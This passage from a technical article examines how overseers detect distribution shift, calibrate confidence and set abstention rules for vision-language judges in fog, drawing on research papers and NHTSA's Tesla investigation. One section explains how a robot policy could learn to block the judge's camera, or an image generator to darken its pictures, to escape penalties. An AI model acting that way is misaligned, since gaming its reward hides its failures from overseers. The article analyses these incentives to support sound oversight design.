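independent frames would. For 20 frames with a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9 frames. This may be one reason why pooling helped so little in TRIM, where using four frames spanning 1.5 seconds raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. That monitor also looks for missed objects, which can appear and disappear within seconds.

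Frames taken 30 seconds apart would be less alike, and fog would usually still affect all of them. Collecting 20 of them would take ten minutes, which is far too slow for a moving car but acceptable for someone filtering a dataset. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends monitoring over several time spans, because some changes, such as a lighting failure, are sudden and others, such as plant growth, are slow.

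A two-sample test compares a whole batch with the reference set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses one number per image, such as its contrast, its nearest-neighbour distance or the judge's score. Write F(t) for the share of images with a value of at most t. The test statistic is

D = maximum over t of |F_ref(t) − F_new(t)|

If 10% of reference frames and 60% of recent frames have a contrast below some value, D is at least 0.5. With 1,000 reference frames and 200 new ones, all independent, a D above about 0.105 would occur by chance in only 5% of tests. To compare whole embeddings, a common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy:

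MMD² = average k(ref, ref′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(ref, new)

where k measures the similarity of two embeddings. The result is close to 0 if images from different batches are as similar as images from the same batch.

Repeating a test raises the chance of a false alarm. An overseer who ran an independent test every hour, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would have a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in a day. To account for this, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) sets its threshold from the largest value of D over a whole stream of ordinary data.

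Another solution is a conformal martingale, which works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Each new image gets a p-value, roughly the share of reference images that are at least as unusual. The bettor starts with a capital of 1, and one possible bet multiplies it after each image by

½ × p^(−1/2)

Each frame multiplies the capital by a factor that averages 1 if nothing has changed. As *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) describes, the overseer raises an alarm if the capital ever exceeds 1/α. If images arrive in random order from the same source, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, however often the overseer checks. With α = 1%, the threshold is 100. A frame with a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, so three in a row raise it from 1 to 125 and trigger the alarm.

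The same bet takes much longer to detect fog that arrives late. Over 100 ordinary frames, the capital would typically fall to about 4 billionths, and it would then take 15 such foggy frames to trigger the alarm. *Online Shift Detection* tries to avoid this delay by running bets that start at different points, but the false alarm rate of that version has only been measured, not guaranteed for the whole period.

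The reference set can also become contaminated. Some methods compare each new image with every image received so far, including recent foggy ones, so fog gradually comes to look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) recommends keeping the reference set fixed and allowing for the error caused by its limited size.

A fixed reference set needs to cover ordinary variation, or the alarm will sound every evening when it gets dark. Weather also lasts for hours, which breaks the assumption that images arrive in random order. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows the effect on a camera detector that was allowed to miss at most 20% of objects. The detector exceeded that limit in fog when it used a single confidence threshold for all weather, but stayed within it when each kind of weather had its own threshold, though with between 1.6 and 117 false detections per image.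 An overseer could similarly keep separate reference sets for day, night and rain, so that a foggy night is compared with clear nights.

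## How far should a judge's confidence fall when the image gets worse?

A shift detector can alert the overseer to fog, but it doesn't show how much less to trust each verdict. The judge's confidence could show this if it were calibrated, meaning that it matched how often the judge was right. Of 100 verdicts with a confidence of 0.9, about 90 should be right. In fog, confidence should therefore fall as much as accuracy does.

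How far a judge's confidence should fall depends on how accurate it is on the worse images. Hossain and colleagues' judge of power-line photographs became less confident in fog, but without a measure of its accuracy, we can't tell whether the drop was too large or too small.

A quality score, such as those GPT-4o gave to descriptions of hidden traffic signs, isn't a confidence level either. Before using it as one, a tester would have to find out how often answers with each score are correct.

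### One correction for two kinds of weather

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ (number in bin / total) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a judge has a confidence of 0.9 in every verdict on 100 clean images and 100 foggy ones, and is right on 88 of the clean images and 60 of the foggy ones. All the verdicts fall in one bin, so the calibration error is |0.88 − 0.90| = 0.02 on the clean images and |0.60 − 0.90| = 0.30 on the foggy ones. Accuracy measured on 100 images has a margin of about 0.06 either way, so chance could easily explain the error on the clean images but not the error on the foggy ones.

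*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommends a correction called temperature scaling, which it describes as the simplest method and often the most effective. It divides the model's raw scores by a positive number T, the temperature. For a judge that chooses between two answers, this gives

confidence = sigmoid(d / T)

where d is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. A confidence of 0.9 means that d = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. To lower it to 0.6, d / T must equal ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405, so T is about 5.4. That repairs the foggy set, but the same temperature also lowers the judge's confidence on clean images to 0.6, although it is right on 88% of them.

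| Temperature | Confidence | Error, clean | Error, foggy | Error, all 200 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 1.1, fitted to clean images | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| 2.1, fitted to both | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 5.4, fitted to foggy images | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

No single temperature works for both sets. Fitting one to the mixture gives an overall error of zero, so a tester who pooled the images would find the judge perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence is off by 0.14 in both kinds of weather. An overseer could fit a separate temperature for fog, but would need labelled foggy images and a reliable way to detect fog. Since fog varies in thickness, two temperatures might not be enough.

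Temperature scaling also doesn't change the verdicts, so it doesn't affect accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. When the judge chooses between two answers, it doesn't change how the images rank by confidence either, so it can't help the overseer find the 40 wrong verdicts among those on foggy images.

A judge can therefore have a low ECE even if its confidence is useless for choosing between verdicts. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving the same average probabilities for every input. They also use the Brier score, where lower is better. For a single verdict, it can be written as (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A judge that is right in 60 of 100 foggy verdicts, with a confidence of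 0.6 in each, would have an average Brier score of 0.24. A second judge might also be right 60 times, but with a confidence of 0.9 in 20 verdicts (18 right) and 0.525 in the other 80 (42 right). Both judges would have an ECE of zero, but the second would have a Brier score of 0.22, and an overseer could reasonably keep its 20 confident verdicts.

### When the correction comes from clean data

In the classic experiment on calibration under shift, Ovadia's team trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 16 kinds of corruption at five intensities. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images kept the calibration error low under slight corruption, but the error grew considerably as the corruption worsened. On a dataset of advertising clicks, temperature scaling gave worse Brier scores under shift than no scaling.

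Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked best on the image datasets, and five networks gave most of the benefit. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or strong corruption. Separately trained networks tend to disagree about unfamiliar images, and averaging conflicting predictions lowers confidence. Averaging would help less with judges that share a bias. The classifiers in the experiment are old and much simpler than a VLM, so the results are more useful for understanding how calibration fails than for estimating the size of the failure today.

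LeVine and colleagues also measured calibration in their translation experiment with a text reward model. The last column below gives average confidence, calculated here as accuracy plus calibration error on the assumption that the model was overconfident in every bin.

| Translated text | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% | 86.8% |
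| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81.1% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84.2% |

When the responses were translated, the model's accuracy fell by almost 7 points, but its implied confidence fell by only about 1.

To vary the size of the shift, the researchers also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. Calibration was worst when the responses were only somewhat garbled, because accuracy dropped faster than confidence. As the responses became nonsense, confidence fell sharply to match accuracy, and calibration ended up better than on ordinary text. But a judge that guesses with confidence near 0.5 is well calibrated and still useless. LeVine's team also acknowledge that it is unclear whether one of two nonsensical summaries is still better than the other.

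If image judges behave in the same way, moderate fog is more dangerous than thick fog. But an image is part of the prompt, and garbling the prompts barely affected calibration. The reward model apparently relied little on the prompt, since even completely random prompts lowered its accuracy and confidence less than the researchers expected. If a judge ignores its image, its calibration would also barely change in fog.

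### How answer probabilities move

Direct evidence about images comes from VLMs that answer questions. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) built the BENCH-C benchmark, which has 849 multiple-choice questions, 19 corruptions and five severities. They gave 13 VLMs each question once with a clean image and once with a corrupted one, and recorded the probability the models assigned to each option.

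For each answer, they measured the gap between outcome and confidence, |outcome − confidence|. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 has a gap of 0.1, and a wrong one with the same confidence has a gap of 0.9. These are the averages over all models, corruptions and severities:

| Answer on clean image, then on corrupted image | Share of cases | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 39.9% | +0.019 |
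| Right, wrong | 12.0% | +0.679 |
| Wrong, right | 4.8% | −0.516 |
| Wrong, wrong | 43.2% | −0.006 |

Accuracy fell by 7.2 points overall, which is the share of answers that became wrong minus the share that became right. In the 83% of cases where corruption didn't change whether the answer was right, average confidence fell by only about 1 point.

The answers that became wrong are more worrying. If c is the confidence in the original right answer and c′ is the confidence in the new wrong one, the gap rose from 1 − c to c′, a change of c + c′ − 1. An average change of 0.679 means that the two confidences add up to 1.679 on average, or 0.84 each if they were equal. Even if the models had been completely certain of every original answer, their confidence in the new wrong answers would have averaged 0.68, so they evidently didn't become unsure before they became wrong.

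Sui's team combine such changes into a robustness score, which counts any loss of confidence in an answer that stays right as damage. That is too strict for calibration. If a model is right on 60 of 100 foggy images and can't tell which 60, it should lower its confidence in all its answers, including the right ones. Some of what the researchers call silent degradation is therefore appropriate caution.

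The shares in the table also don't show how common these failures are in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately kept questions on which three small VLMs changed their answers under corruption. This selection also left fewer questions about driving. The researchers treat the probabilities as suitable for comparing a model with itself, not as calibrated confidence.

### Weighing a blurred picture against clear text

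A well-calibrated judge should also give a blurred picture less weight than a sharp one. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested whether VLMs do this. Each of their 2,765 examples pairs a question with a passage and an image that support different answers, such as a passage describing a grey sky and a picture showing a blue one. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages with random ones, each at six levels of severity, and measured how strongly four small open VLMs preferred the answer supported by the passage.

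The preference moved smoothly towards whichever source was less damaged. A simple rule predicted most of it:

log-odds of the text's answer = β_T × text evidence + β_V × image evidence + prior

The prior is the model's preference when it receives only the question. The text evidence is how far the passage alone moves the log-odds from that prior, and the image evidence is how far the picture alone moves them. The weights β_T and β_V are fixed for each model and dataset. Barua's team fitted them on examples with at most one damaged source. When both sources were damaged, the rule explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models' preferences and 69% in the fourth's. A rule in which the model follows whichever source makes it more confident did much worse. The weights also worked for blacked-out patches and less relevant passages without refitting.

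So the models give less weight to damaged evidence, roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash even gave text evidence only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight of image evidence. The answer often followed the text anyway because undamaged passages supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as undamaged pictures, presumably since a passage states its answer outright.

But this doesn't make the models calibrated. The experiment measures evidence by how each model responds to one source alone, so a model that is overconfident about a blurred picture can still follow the rule perfectly. Neither answer counts as correct in these conflicts, so the study can't compare the models' confidence with their accuracy.

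As in the earlier Bayes' rule example, weaker image evidence moves the model towards what the text suggests. That is reasonable if the text comes from an independent source. But when a VLM judges a policy's answer about a foggy crossing, the policy wrote that answer from the same foggy frame. Its detailed description of a pedestrian may be a guess, and a judge that applied this rule would count the guess as independent evidence. No one appears to have tested whether judges do this, but it would be consistent with Cai and colleagues' study, in which plausible explanations offset the judges' caution about blank images.

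### Training confidence to follow image quality

Temperature scaling adjusts a finished model. Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a VLM to write a confidence with each answer and penalise it when that confidence is out of order. The model answers each question several times. Within such a group, a right answer should have a higher confidence than a wrong one by at least a margin m:

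ranking penalty = max(0, m − (confidence in right answer − confidence in wrong answer))

They also pair each clean image with a corrupted copy at severity s, from 0 to 1:

corruption penalty = max(0, corrupted confidence − clean confidence + m′ + α × s)

The required drop in confidence is m′ + αs, so it grows with the severity s. If m′ were 0.05 and α were 0.2, a corruption of severity 0.5 would require a drop of 0.15. A model whose confidence fell only from 0.90 on the clean image to 0.85 on the corrupted one would incur a penalty of 0.10. Neither penalty requires people to label the correct confidence.

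Here are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over six benchmarks. The ordinary version had the same kind of reinforcement learning without the two penalties.

| Measure and training | Clean | Mild corruption | Severe corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, ordinary | 0.323 | 0.326 | 0.340 |
| Calibration error, both penalties | 0.270 | 0.287 | 0.294 |
| Accuracy, ordinary | 63.0% | 63.1% | 61.8% |
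| Accuracy, both penalties | 64.3% | 63.4% | 62.4% |

On average, the penalties lowered the calibration error from 0.330 to 0.284 and slightly raised accuracy. But they lowered the error at least as much on clean images (by 0.053) as on severely corrupted ones (by 0.046). If all the error was overconfidence, the trained model's average confidence was about 0.91 on clean images and 0.92 on severely corrupted ones. Training seems to have made the model less confident overall, but not to have made its confidence fall as the images got worse. Confidence did not need to fall much on these benchmarks, since severe corruption lowered the model's accuracy by only about 2 points.

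The corruption penalty also sets a questionable target, because it requires confidence to drop for every corrupted image, whether or not the corruption hides anything relevant. When a person on the crossing is still visible through light fog, a judge's confidence should hardly change. Severity only approximates how much evidence is lost, so a better target would be the drop in accuracy, or in human readability, at each severity.

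Stronger corruption during training didn't help either. The versions Cui and colleagues trained at a fixed severity of 0.6 or above were worse calibrated at every test severity than those trained at 0.2 or 0.4. The method hasn't been tested on judges, but a developer could apply it to one by treating verdicts as the answers, since it requires only knowing which verdicts are right.

### Intervals that widen under some kinds of damage

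*BEiTScore++* (Gomes, Martins and Zerva, 2026) extends a learned judge that rates how well a caption fits an image on a scale from 0 to 1. The extended judge also gives an interval that shows how uncertain the score is. A 90% interval should contain the human rating nine times out of ten.

In training, the penalty for a 90% interval is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the human rating falls outside it. For an interval from 0.5 to 0.9 and a human rating of 0.4, the penalty is 0.4 + 20 × 0.1 = 2.4. Widening the interval to include 0.4 would lower the penalty to 0.5. The model therefore learns to give wide intervals where its errors tend to be large and narrow ones elsewhere.

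The researchers then degraded the pictures. Moderate blur raised the median width from about 0.40 to 0.45. Noise, JPEG compression, hidden patches and warping raised the average width by 0.01 to 0.03, while changes to contrast and colour left it the same.

Ignoring colour changes that leave the content visible is sensible, but a judge that has learned to do this may be overconfident in fog or darkness. Fog lowers contrast as well as hiding detail, and the judge may treat darkness as another harmless change in lighting. Its intervals might then stay narrow even after a dark coat has disappeared into a dark road. This is a hypothesis, because Gomes's team didn't test fog or darkness.

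Moderate blur widened the intervals, but the strongest blur narrowed them. Gomes and colleagues think this happened because the model became confident that the caption didn't match the picture. That is a serious failure if the caption was accurate, because an unreadable picture can't show that a caption is wrong. An overseer who treated narrow intervals as a sign of reliability would put the most trust in some of the worst verdicts.

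The experiment also doesn't show whether the wider intervals were wide enough, because it didn't measure how often they still contained a suitable human rating. Gomes's team checked this only on undamaged pictures, after a final adjustment aimed at 90% coverage. The larger model's intervals contained the human rating in 81% to 97% of cases on three datasets that contributed to the adjustment, but in only 77% and 64% on two unfamiliar ones. The adjustment relies on a conformal guarantee, which assumes that new cases resemble those used to make the adjustment.

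### What a conformal guarantee promises

Conformal methods use a model's past errors to give a guarantee about future ones, without assuming that its confidence is accurate. In the simplest version, an overseer might start with 99 captioned pictures that each have a judge's score and a human rating. The overseer computes the distance between the score and the rating for each picture. If the 90th smallest distance is 0.25, the overseer reports every new score as plus or minus 0.25.

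The guarantee requires the new picture to be exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that any order of the 100 pictures was equally likely. Its distance is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it ranks among the 90 smallest is at least 90%. When it does, the interval contains the human rating. The guarantee holds even for a poor judge, but the intervals are wide.

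The coverage guarantee applies to the average over all pictures. If 90% of the pictures are clear and 10% are foggy, the intervals could contain the human rating for 97% of the clear pictures and only 27% of the foggy ones, and overall coverage would still be 90%.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, use a related method to control how often a judge is wrong when it gives a verdict. Their judges read only text and decide whether answers to factual questions are true. The user chooses a maximum error rate, such as 20%, and the judge withholds any verdict that is too uncertain. The uncertainty threshold comes from questions with known answers:

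1. Run the judge on the labelled questions and record each verdict, its uncertainty and whether it was right.
2. For each possible threshold, count the verdicts that the judge would give and how many of those are wrong.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate, since a low count of errors may be luck. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the highest error rate at which so few errors would still occur at least 5% of the time.
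4. Use the loosest threshold whose bound stays below the chosen maximum.

For example, 4 errors in 100 verdicts give a bound of 8.9%, low enough to promise an error rate of at most 10%, while 5 errors give 10.2%, which is slightly too high. Even with no errors, the method needs at least 29 verdicts to support that promise.

The average error rate stayed at or below the chosen limit in every test, across four judges, two models under evaluation and four sets of questions. To stay within the limit, the judges withheld verdicts. On the two harder sets, they gave verdicts on at most 2% of the questions when the limit was 5%, and on 14% to 86% when it was 20%. Those figures include a second attempt with web search results whenever the judge was unsure.

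The formal guarantee is slightly weaker than it looks because it applies to thresholds fixed in advance, while the main method searches through many and may find one that looks good by luck. Badshah's team also report a more conservative version that corrects for the search.

### Why fog breaks the promise

The earlier judge, which has a confidence of 0.9 in every verdict, makes 12 errors on the 100 clean images. This gives an upper bound of 18.7% on its error rate, so the overseer can promise a rate below 20%. In fog the judge's confidence stays at 0.9, so its verdicts still pass the threshold, but 40% of them are wrong. The calculation was correct for clean images, but the promise doesn't carry over to foggy ones because the two are not exchangeable.

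How badly the promise fails depends on the weather. If a share f of the images is foggy and the error rates are 12% and 40%, the overall error rate is

0.12 + 0.28 × f

The error rate stays below 20% as long as less than 29% of the images are foggy. When all of them are foggy, the error rate is twice the promised maximum.

A change in the inputs causes such a failure only if it changes the error rate among the verdicts that pass the threshold. Badshah's team repeated their web searches about three months later and got largely different pages, but the judge's error rate stayed below every limit they had set. They warn, however, that changing the task, the judge or the model under evaluation requires a new calibration. A reward model faces that last change continually as its policy learns.

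### What reweighting can restore

If the labelled set contains some foggy images but too few, the overseer can give them more weight. Each labelled case z gets the weight

w(z) = P_new(z) / P_ref(z)

which is how much more common such cases are now than in the labelled set. Suppose that set has 900 clear images with 108 errors and 100 foggy ones with 40 errors, and the judge's verdicts on all of them pass the threshold. The plain error rate is 14.8%. If half of the new images are foggy, each clear image gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 and each foggy one a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The weighted errors are 60 + 200 = 260 out of 1,000, or 26%, which is the rate that the overseer should expect.

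Reweighting has a cost in precision, because most of the estimate now rests on 100 images. A standard formula for the effective sample size is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

It gives 360 here, so the 1,000 labelled images are about as informative as 360 images from the new mixture. The Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply directly to weighted counts, so the overseer needs a different bound or a separate Clopper–Pearson bound for each kind of weather.

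The method also requires the relation between an input and its correct verdict to stay the same, as it does under covariate shift. If the weights are known, the method can restore the conformal guarantee for the new mixture. In practice the overseer has to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to distinguish new cases from labelled ones, and errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee. The weights have to account for changes in the policy's answers as well as in the images.

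Reweighting can't help if the labelled set contains no foggy images, because there is nothing to give more weight to. Images with light fog don't show how the judge behaves in thick fog, either. Someone has to label foggy frames, and once enough of them have labels, the overseer can calibrate a separate threshold for fog. But for the judge in the example, which gives every foggy verdict a confidence of 0.9, no threshold can separate the 60 right verdicts from the 40 wrong ones. Since 40% are wrong, the method would withhold them all under a 20% limit.

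## What should follow when the judge cannot see well enough?

When a judge abstains on a foggy frame, someone still has to decide what to do with the frame and the answers that came with it. Makers of automated cars face a harder version of this problem because the car is already moving when its cameras stop working well.

### Where a car may drive, and what it does elsewhere

Engineers start by writing down the operational design domain, which the SAE J3016 standard defines as the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, including the weather, place and time of day. A domain might cover city streets below 50 km/h, by day or night, with visibility of at least 150 metres. These limits protect people only if the car or its driver can tell when the car is leaving the domain.

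J3016 also defines the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in the lane. A driverless taxi has to reach this state without help. With partial automation, the driver has to watch the road the whole time and take over when necessary, so a good system should at least notice the fog and warn the driver in time.

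ISO 21448, a safety standard published in 2022, covers hazards that can arise when every component works as designed. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor. If fog makes a working detector miss a pedestrian, the case falls under ISO 21448. Developers look for the conditions that trigger such failures, then improve the system or restrict when and where it can operate. They also have to plan for foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

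A learned judge assessing foggy images fits this description well, since it returns a verdict in the usual format without an error message. An overseer could define a domain for it in the same terms and support each limit with test results. For example, the domain could be daytime street photographs from two named cameras with visibility above 150 metres. Outside those limits, the judge would give no verdict by default.

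### The investigation of Tesla's software

In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance software. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024), the document that opened the investigation, lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

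FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect the shift when the cameras can't see well enough and alert the driver in time to react. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports the first-stage findings and raises the count to nine crashes. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

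Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on June 28, 2024, a day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In April 2025 the company announced a "direct photon-counting" method that it said eliminates the effect of glare, but NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed it or in which cars.

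In March 2026 NHTSA moved to an engineering analysis, a second stage that can lead to a recall but is not a finding of a defect. The analysis now covers about 3.2 million vehicles and focuses on whether FSD can detect degradation and alert the driver in time to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, how soon after that it alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres in each second of delay. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system can't recognise at all, how many scenes with fog, glare or dust its training and test data contain, and how many true and false alarms it produces at its chosen threshold. An overseer could ask the developer of a judge nearly all of these questions.

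Some of NHTSA's questions concern what happens after detection. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why and requests any study of the effect on drivers. It also asks about updates meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, including whether they made the system miss more real hazards, and requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us".

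Some of Tesla's answers are not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records one response that is entirely confidential, and Tesla claimed confidentiality for parts of another submission, which explains in detail how FSD works in reduced visibility. Newsday reports that Tesla has argued to regulators and courts that it repeatedly tells drivers the system can't drive by itself and that they must be ready to intervene. The July letter lists public statements that are hard to reconcile with this argument, including a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

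NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23, 2026 to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those about the individual crashes and the radar document. The filings up to that point describe crashes but don't report how often the detector works. We can't tell from nine crashes whether FSD does better or worse than human drivers in fog, because nobody has published how many miles it drives in such conditions. Even the mileage NHTSA requested is broken down by driving mode and vehicle model, not by weather.

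### Driverless taxis in fog, snow and floods

Waymo's taxis, which operate in several US cities, have no driver to warn. The company's safety report describes how a car that meets a sudden change, such as a snowstorm, stops safely until conditions improve. In 2021 Waymo explained how its cars in San Francisco measure fog with their own sensors. The company can also suspend service, as it did in the San Francisco Bay Area on December 25, 2025, during a flash flood warning.

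The flood warning came from outside the cars, before any of them had to recognise deep water. Someone running a judge on dashcam images could similarly look up the weather for the time and place of each frame. The blind spots of the judge's encoder can't affect a weather report, but the report is too coarse to show whether a particular crossing is visible.

Asking people for help also has limits, because they can handle only so many requests at a time. During a large power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark lights as four-way stops, but the cars sometimes sent requests for confirmation to remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

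Fog would have the same effect on the people who review a judge's difficult cases. Suppose a judge grades 10,000 frames a day and normally refers 1% of them to a person. At ten seconds each, the reviewer needs about 17 minutes. If half the frames are foggy one day and the judge refers all of those, the review takes about 14 hours. An overseer who plans for the average day will have too few reviewers on foggy days, when review matters most.

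### A cost rule for abstaining

Write W for the cost of a wrong verdict, A for the cost of abstaining and p for the probability that the verdict is right. A verdict is worth giving when its expected cost is lower than the cost of abstaining:

(1 − p) × W < A, or equivalently p > 1 − A / W

If a wrong verdict costs $2 in later corrections and a human check costs $0.30, the judge should give a verdict only when p, the probability that its verdict is correct, is above 0.85. If a check costs $1, the threshold falls to 0.50. The likelier of two answers always has a probability of at least 0.50, so at that price the judge should never abstain.

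The rule needs the true probability, not the judge's stated confidence. The miscalibrated judge from the calibration example gives every verdict a confidence of 0.9, so it would never abstain at a threshold of 0.85. Never abstaining is correct on clean images, where its 12% error rate costs $0.24 per verdict. In fog, its 40% error rate costs $0.80 per verdict, which is $0.50 more than referring the frame would cost.

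The two possible errors are rarely equally bad. Suppose that wrongly accepting "the crossing is empty" costs $20, wrongly accepting "someone is on the crossing" costs $1, and having a person check costs $0.50. Let q be the probability that someone is there. Accepting "empty" has an expected cost of 20q, which is below $0.50 only if q is under 0.025. Accepting "someone" has an expected cost of 1 − q, which is below $0.50 only if q is over 0.5. If q is between 0.025 and 0.5, the judge should abstain and let a person check. It should therefore abstain even when it is 95% sure the crossing is empty, but it can accept "someone is on the crossing" when it is only 60% sure.

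The calculation also assumes that the check settles the matter. A person who receives the same white frame can't find the pedestrian in it either. If a check costs r, settles a fraction h of the frames, and each frame that stays unsettled costs d, then checking is better than simply discarding the frame when

r + (1 − h) × d < d, or equivalently r < h × d

With r = $0.30 and d = $0.50, human review saves money only if people can settle more than 60% of the frames they receive. In thick fog they won't, so it is cheaper to record "cannot tell" without review. It may still be worth having people check a small sample, because their own "cannot tell" labels show where the judge's domain ends.

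The same inequality applies to asking for another view. A frame from two seconds later may show the pedestrian closer to the camera, and the original file may contain detail that compression removed. In Guan and colleagues' robot experiments, adding a second camera undid most of the harm from the judge's errors. A judge can often get extra views easily because it can wait for them.

### What a withheld reward teaches

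If the judge supplies rewards, abstaining also changes what the policy learns. The simplest option is to leave images the judge can't read out of training. The policy then learns nothing about bad weather, so its behaviour in fog depends on how it generalises from clear images. If it has earned rewards only for definite answers, it will probably give definite answers in fog too.

A worse problem arises if the training program records a withheld reward as zero. Imagine a robot that earns +1 for a success, −1 for a failure, and 0 when the judge can't see the outcome. If it succeeds with probability p when the camera has a clear view, its average reward for a visible attempt is

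p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Suppose a success is scored +1, a failure −1, and an attempt the judge cannot see 0. A robot that succeeds with probability p then has an expected reward of 2p − 1 on a visible attempt, which is negative whenever p is below one half. A robot that fails more often than it succeeds, as most do early in training, therefore gets more reward by blocking the camera. In a GRPO group with two successes, four visible failures and two hidden attempts, the mean reward is −0.25, so each hidden attempt gets a positive advantage of about 0.30 after dividing by the group's standard deviation.

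Dropping the hidden attempts from the group removes that direct reward, but training can still increase hiding. In a simple model where the policy chooses between success, visible failure and hiding, training makes visible failures less likely, and some of the probability they lose goes to hiding. The share of hidden attempts grows as long as visible failures outnumber visible successes. Scoring a hidden attempt as a failure would remove the incentive, but it would also punish a robot for obstructions it couldn't avoid.

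Whether to penalise a policy when the judge can't see well depends on whether the policy controls the view. A robot can move its arm in front of the camera, and an image generator can make its pictures dark or blurry, so both could learn to avoid penalties this way if the judge excuses what it can't see. A policy that answers questions about dashcam frames can't control the visibility. Under GRPO, penalising all its answers to a foggy frame equally would teach it nothing, because the group's mean reward is subtracted from each answer's reward.

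Developers could teach such a policy to abstain by adding simulated fog to clear photographs. The policy would receive the foggy copy and the judge would receive the clear original. A right answer would score 1, a wrong one −3 and "cannot tell" 0. An answer with probability p of being right would then score p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.75. If half the crossings are occupied, guessing in thick fog scores −1 on average, so "cannot tell" is the better answer, and nobody has to label which frames are unreadable. But if 90% of the crossings were empty, always guessing "empty" would score 0.6 on average, and the policy would learn to do that instead. This is a design suggestion, and it works only with simulated fog or a second sensor that shows the truth.

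### Can models decline to answer?

All these schemes need a VLM that abstains when it should. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste tested whether VLMs do this in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), using MM-AQA, a benchmark of 2,079 questions about images and documents. They made about half of the questions unanswerable by hiding, blurring or darkening the evidence, by introducing contradictions, or by changing the question. The table shows results for the 553 questions on science, engineering and medicine. The "warning" is a prompt that describes consequences for wrong answers, and the "verifier" is a second copy of the model that can replace an answer with "I don't know".

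| Model and method | Answerable: right | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary prompt | 60.7% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, warning | 59.7% | 41.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, verifier | 38.2% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5, ordinary prompt | 68.3% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5, asked for a confidence rating | 62.8% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5, warning | 61.8% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5, verifier | 53.6% | 61.7% |

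The models almost never declined to answer when given an ordinary prompt. Just asking GPT-5 to rate its confidence from 1 to 5 made it decline eight times as often. The verifier caught many more unanswerable questions, but the published rates imply that it also made Claude decline about half of the answerable ones. No system scored above 65% on both halves of the test.

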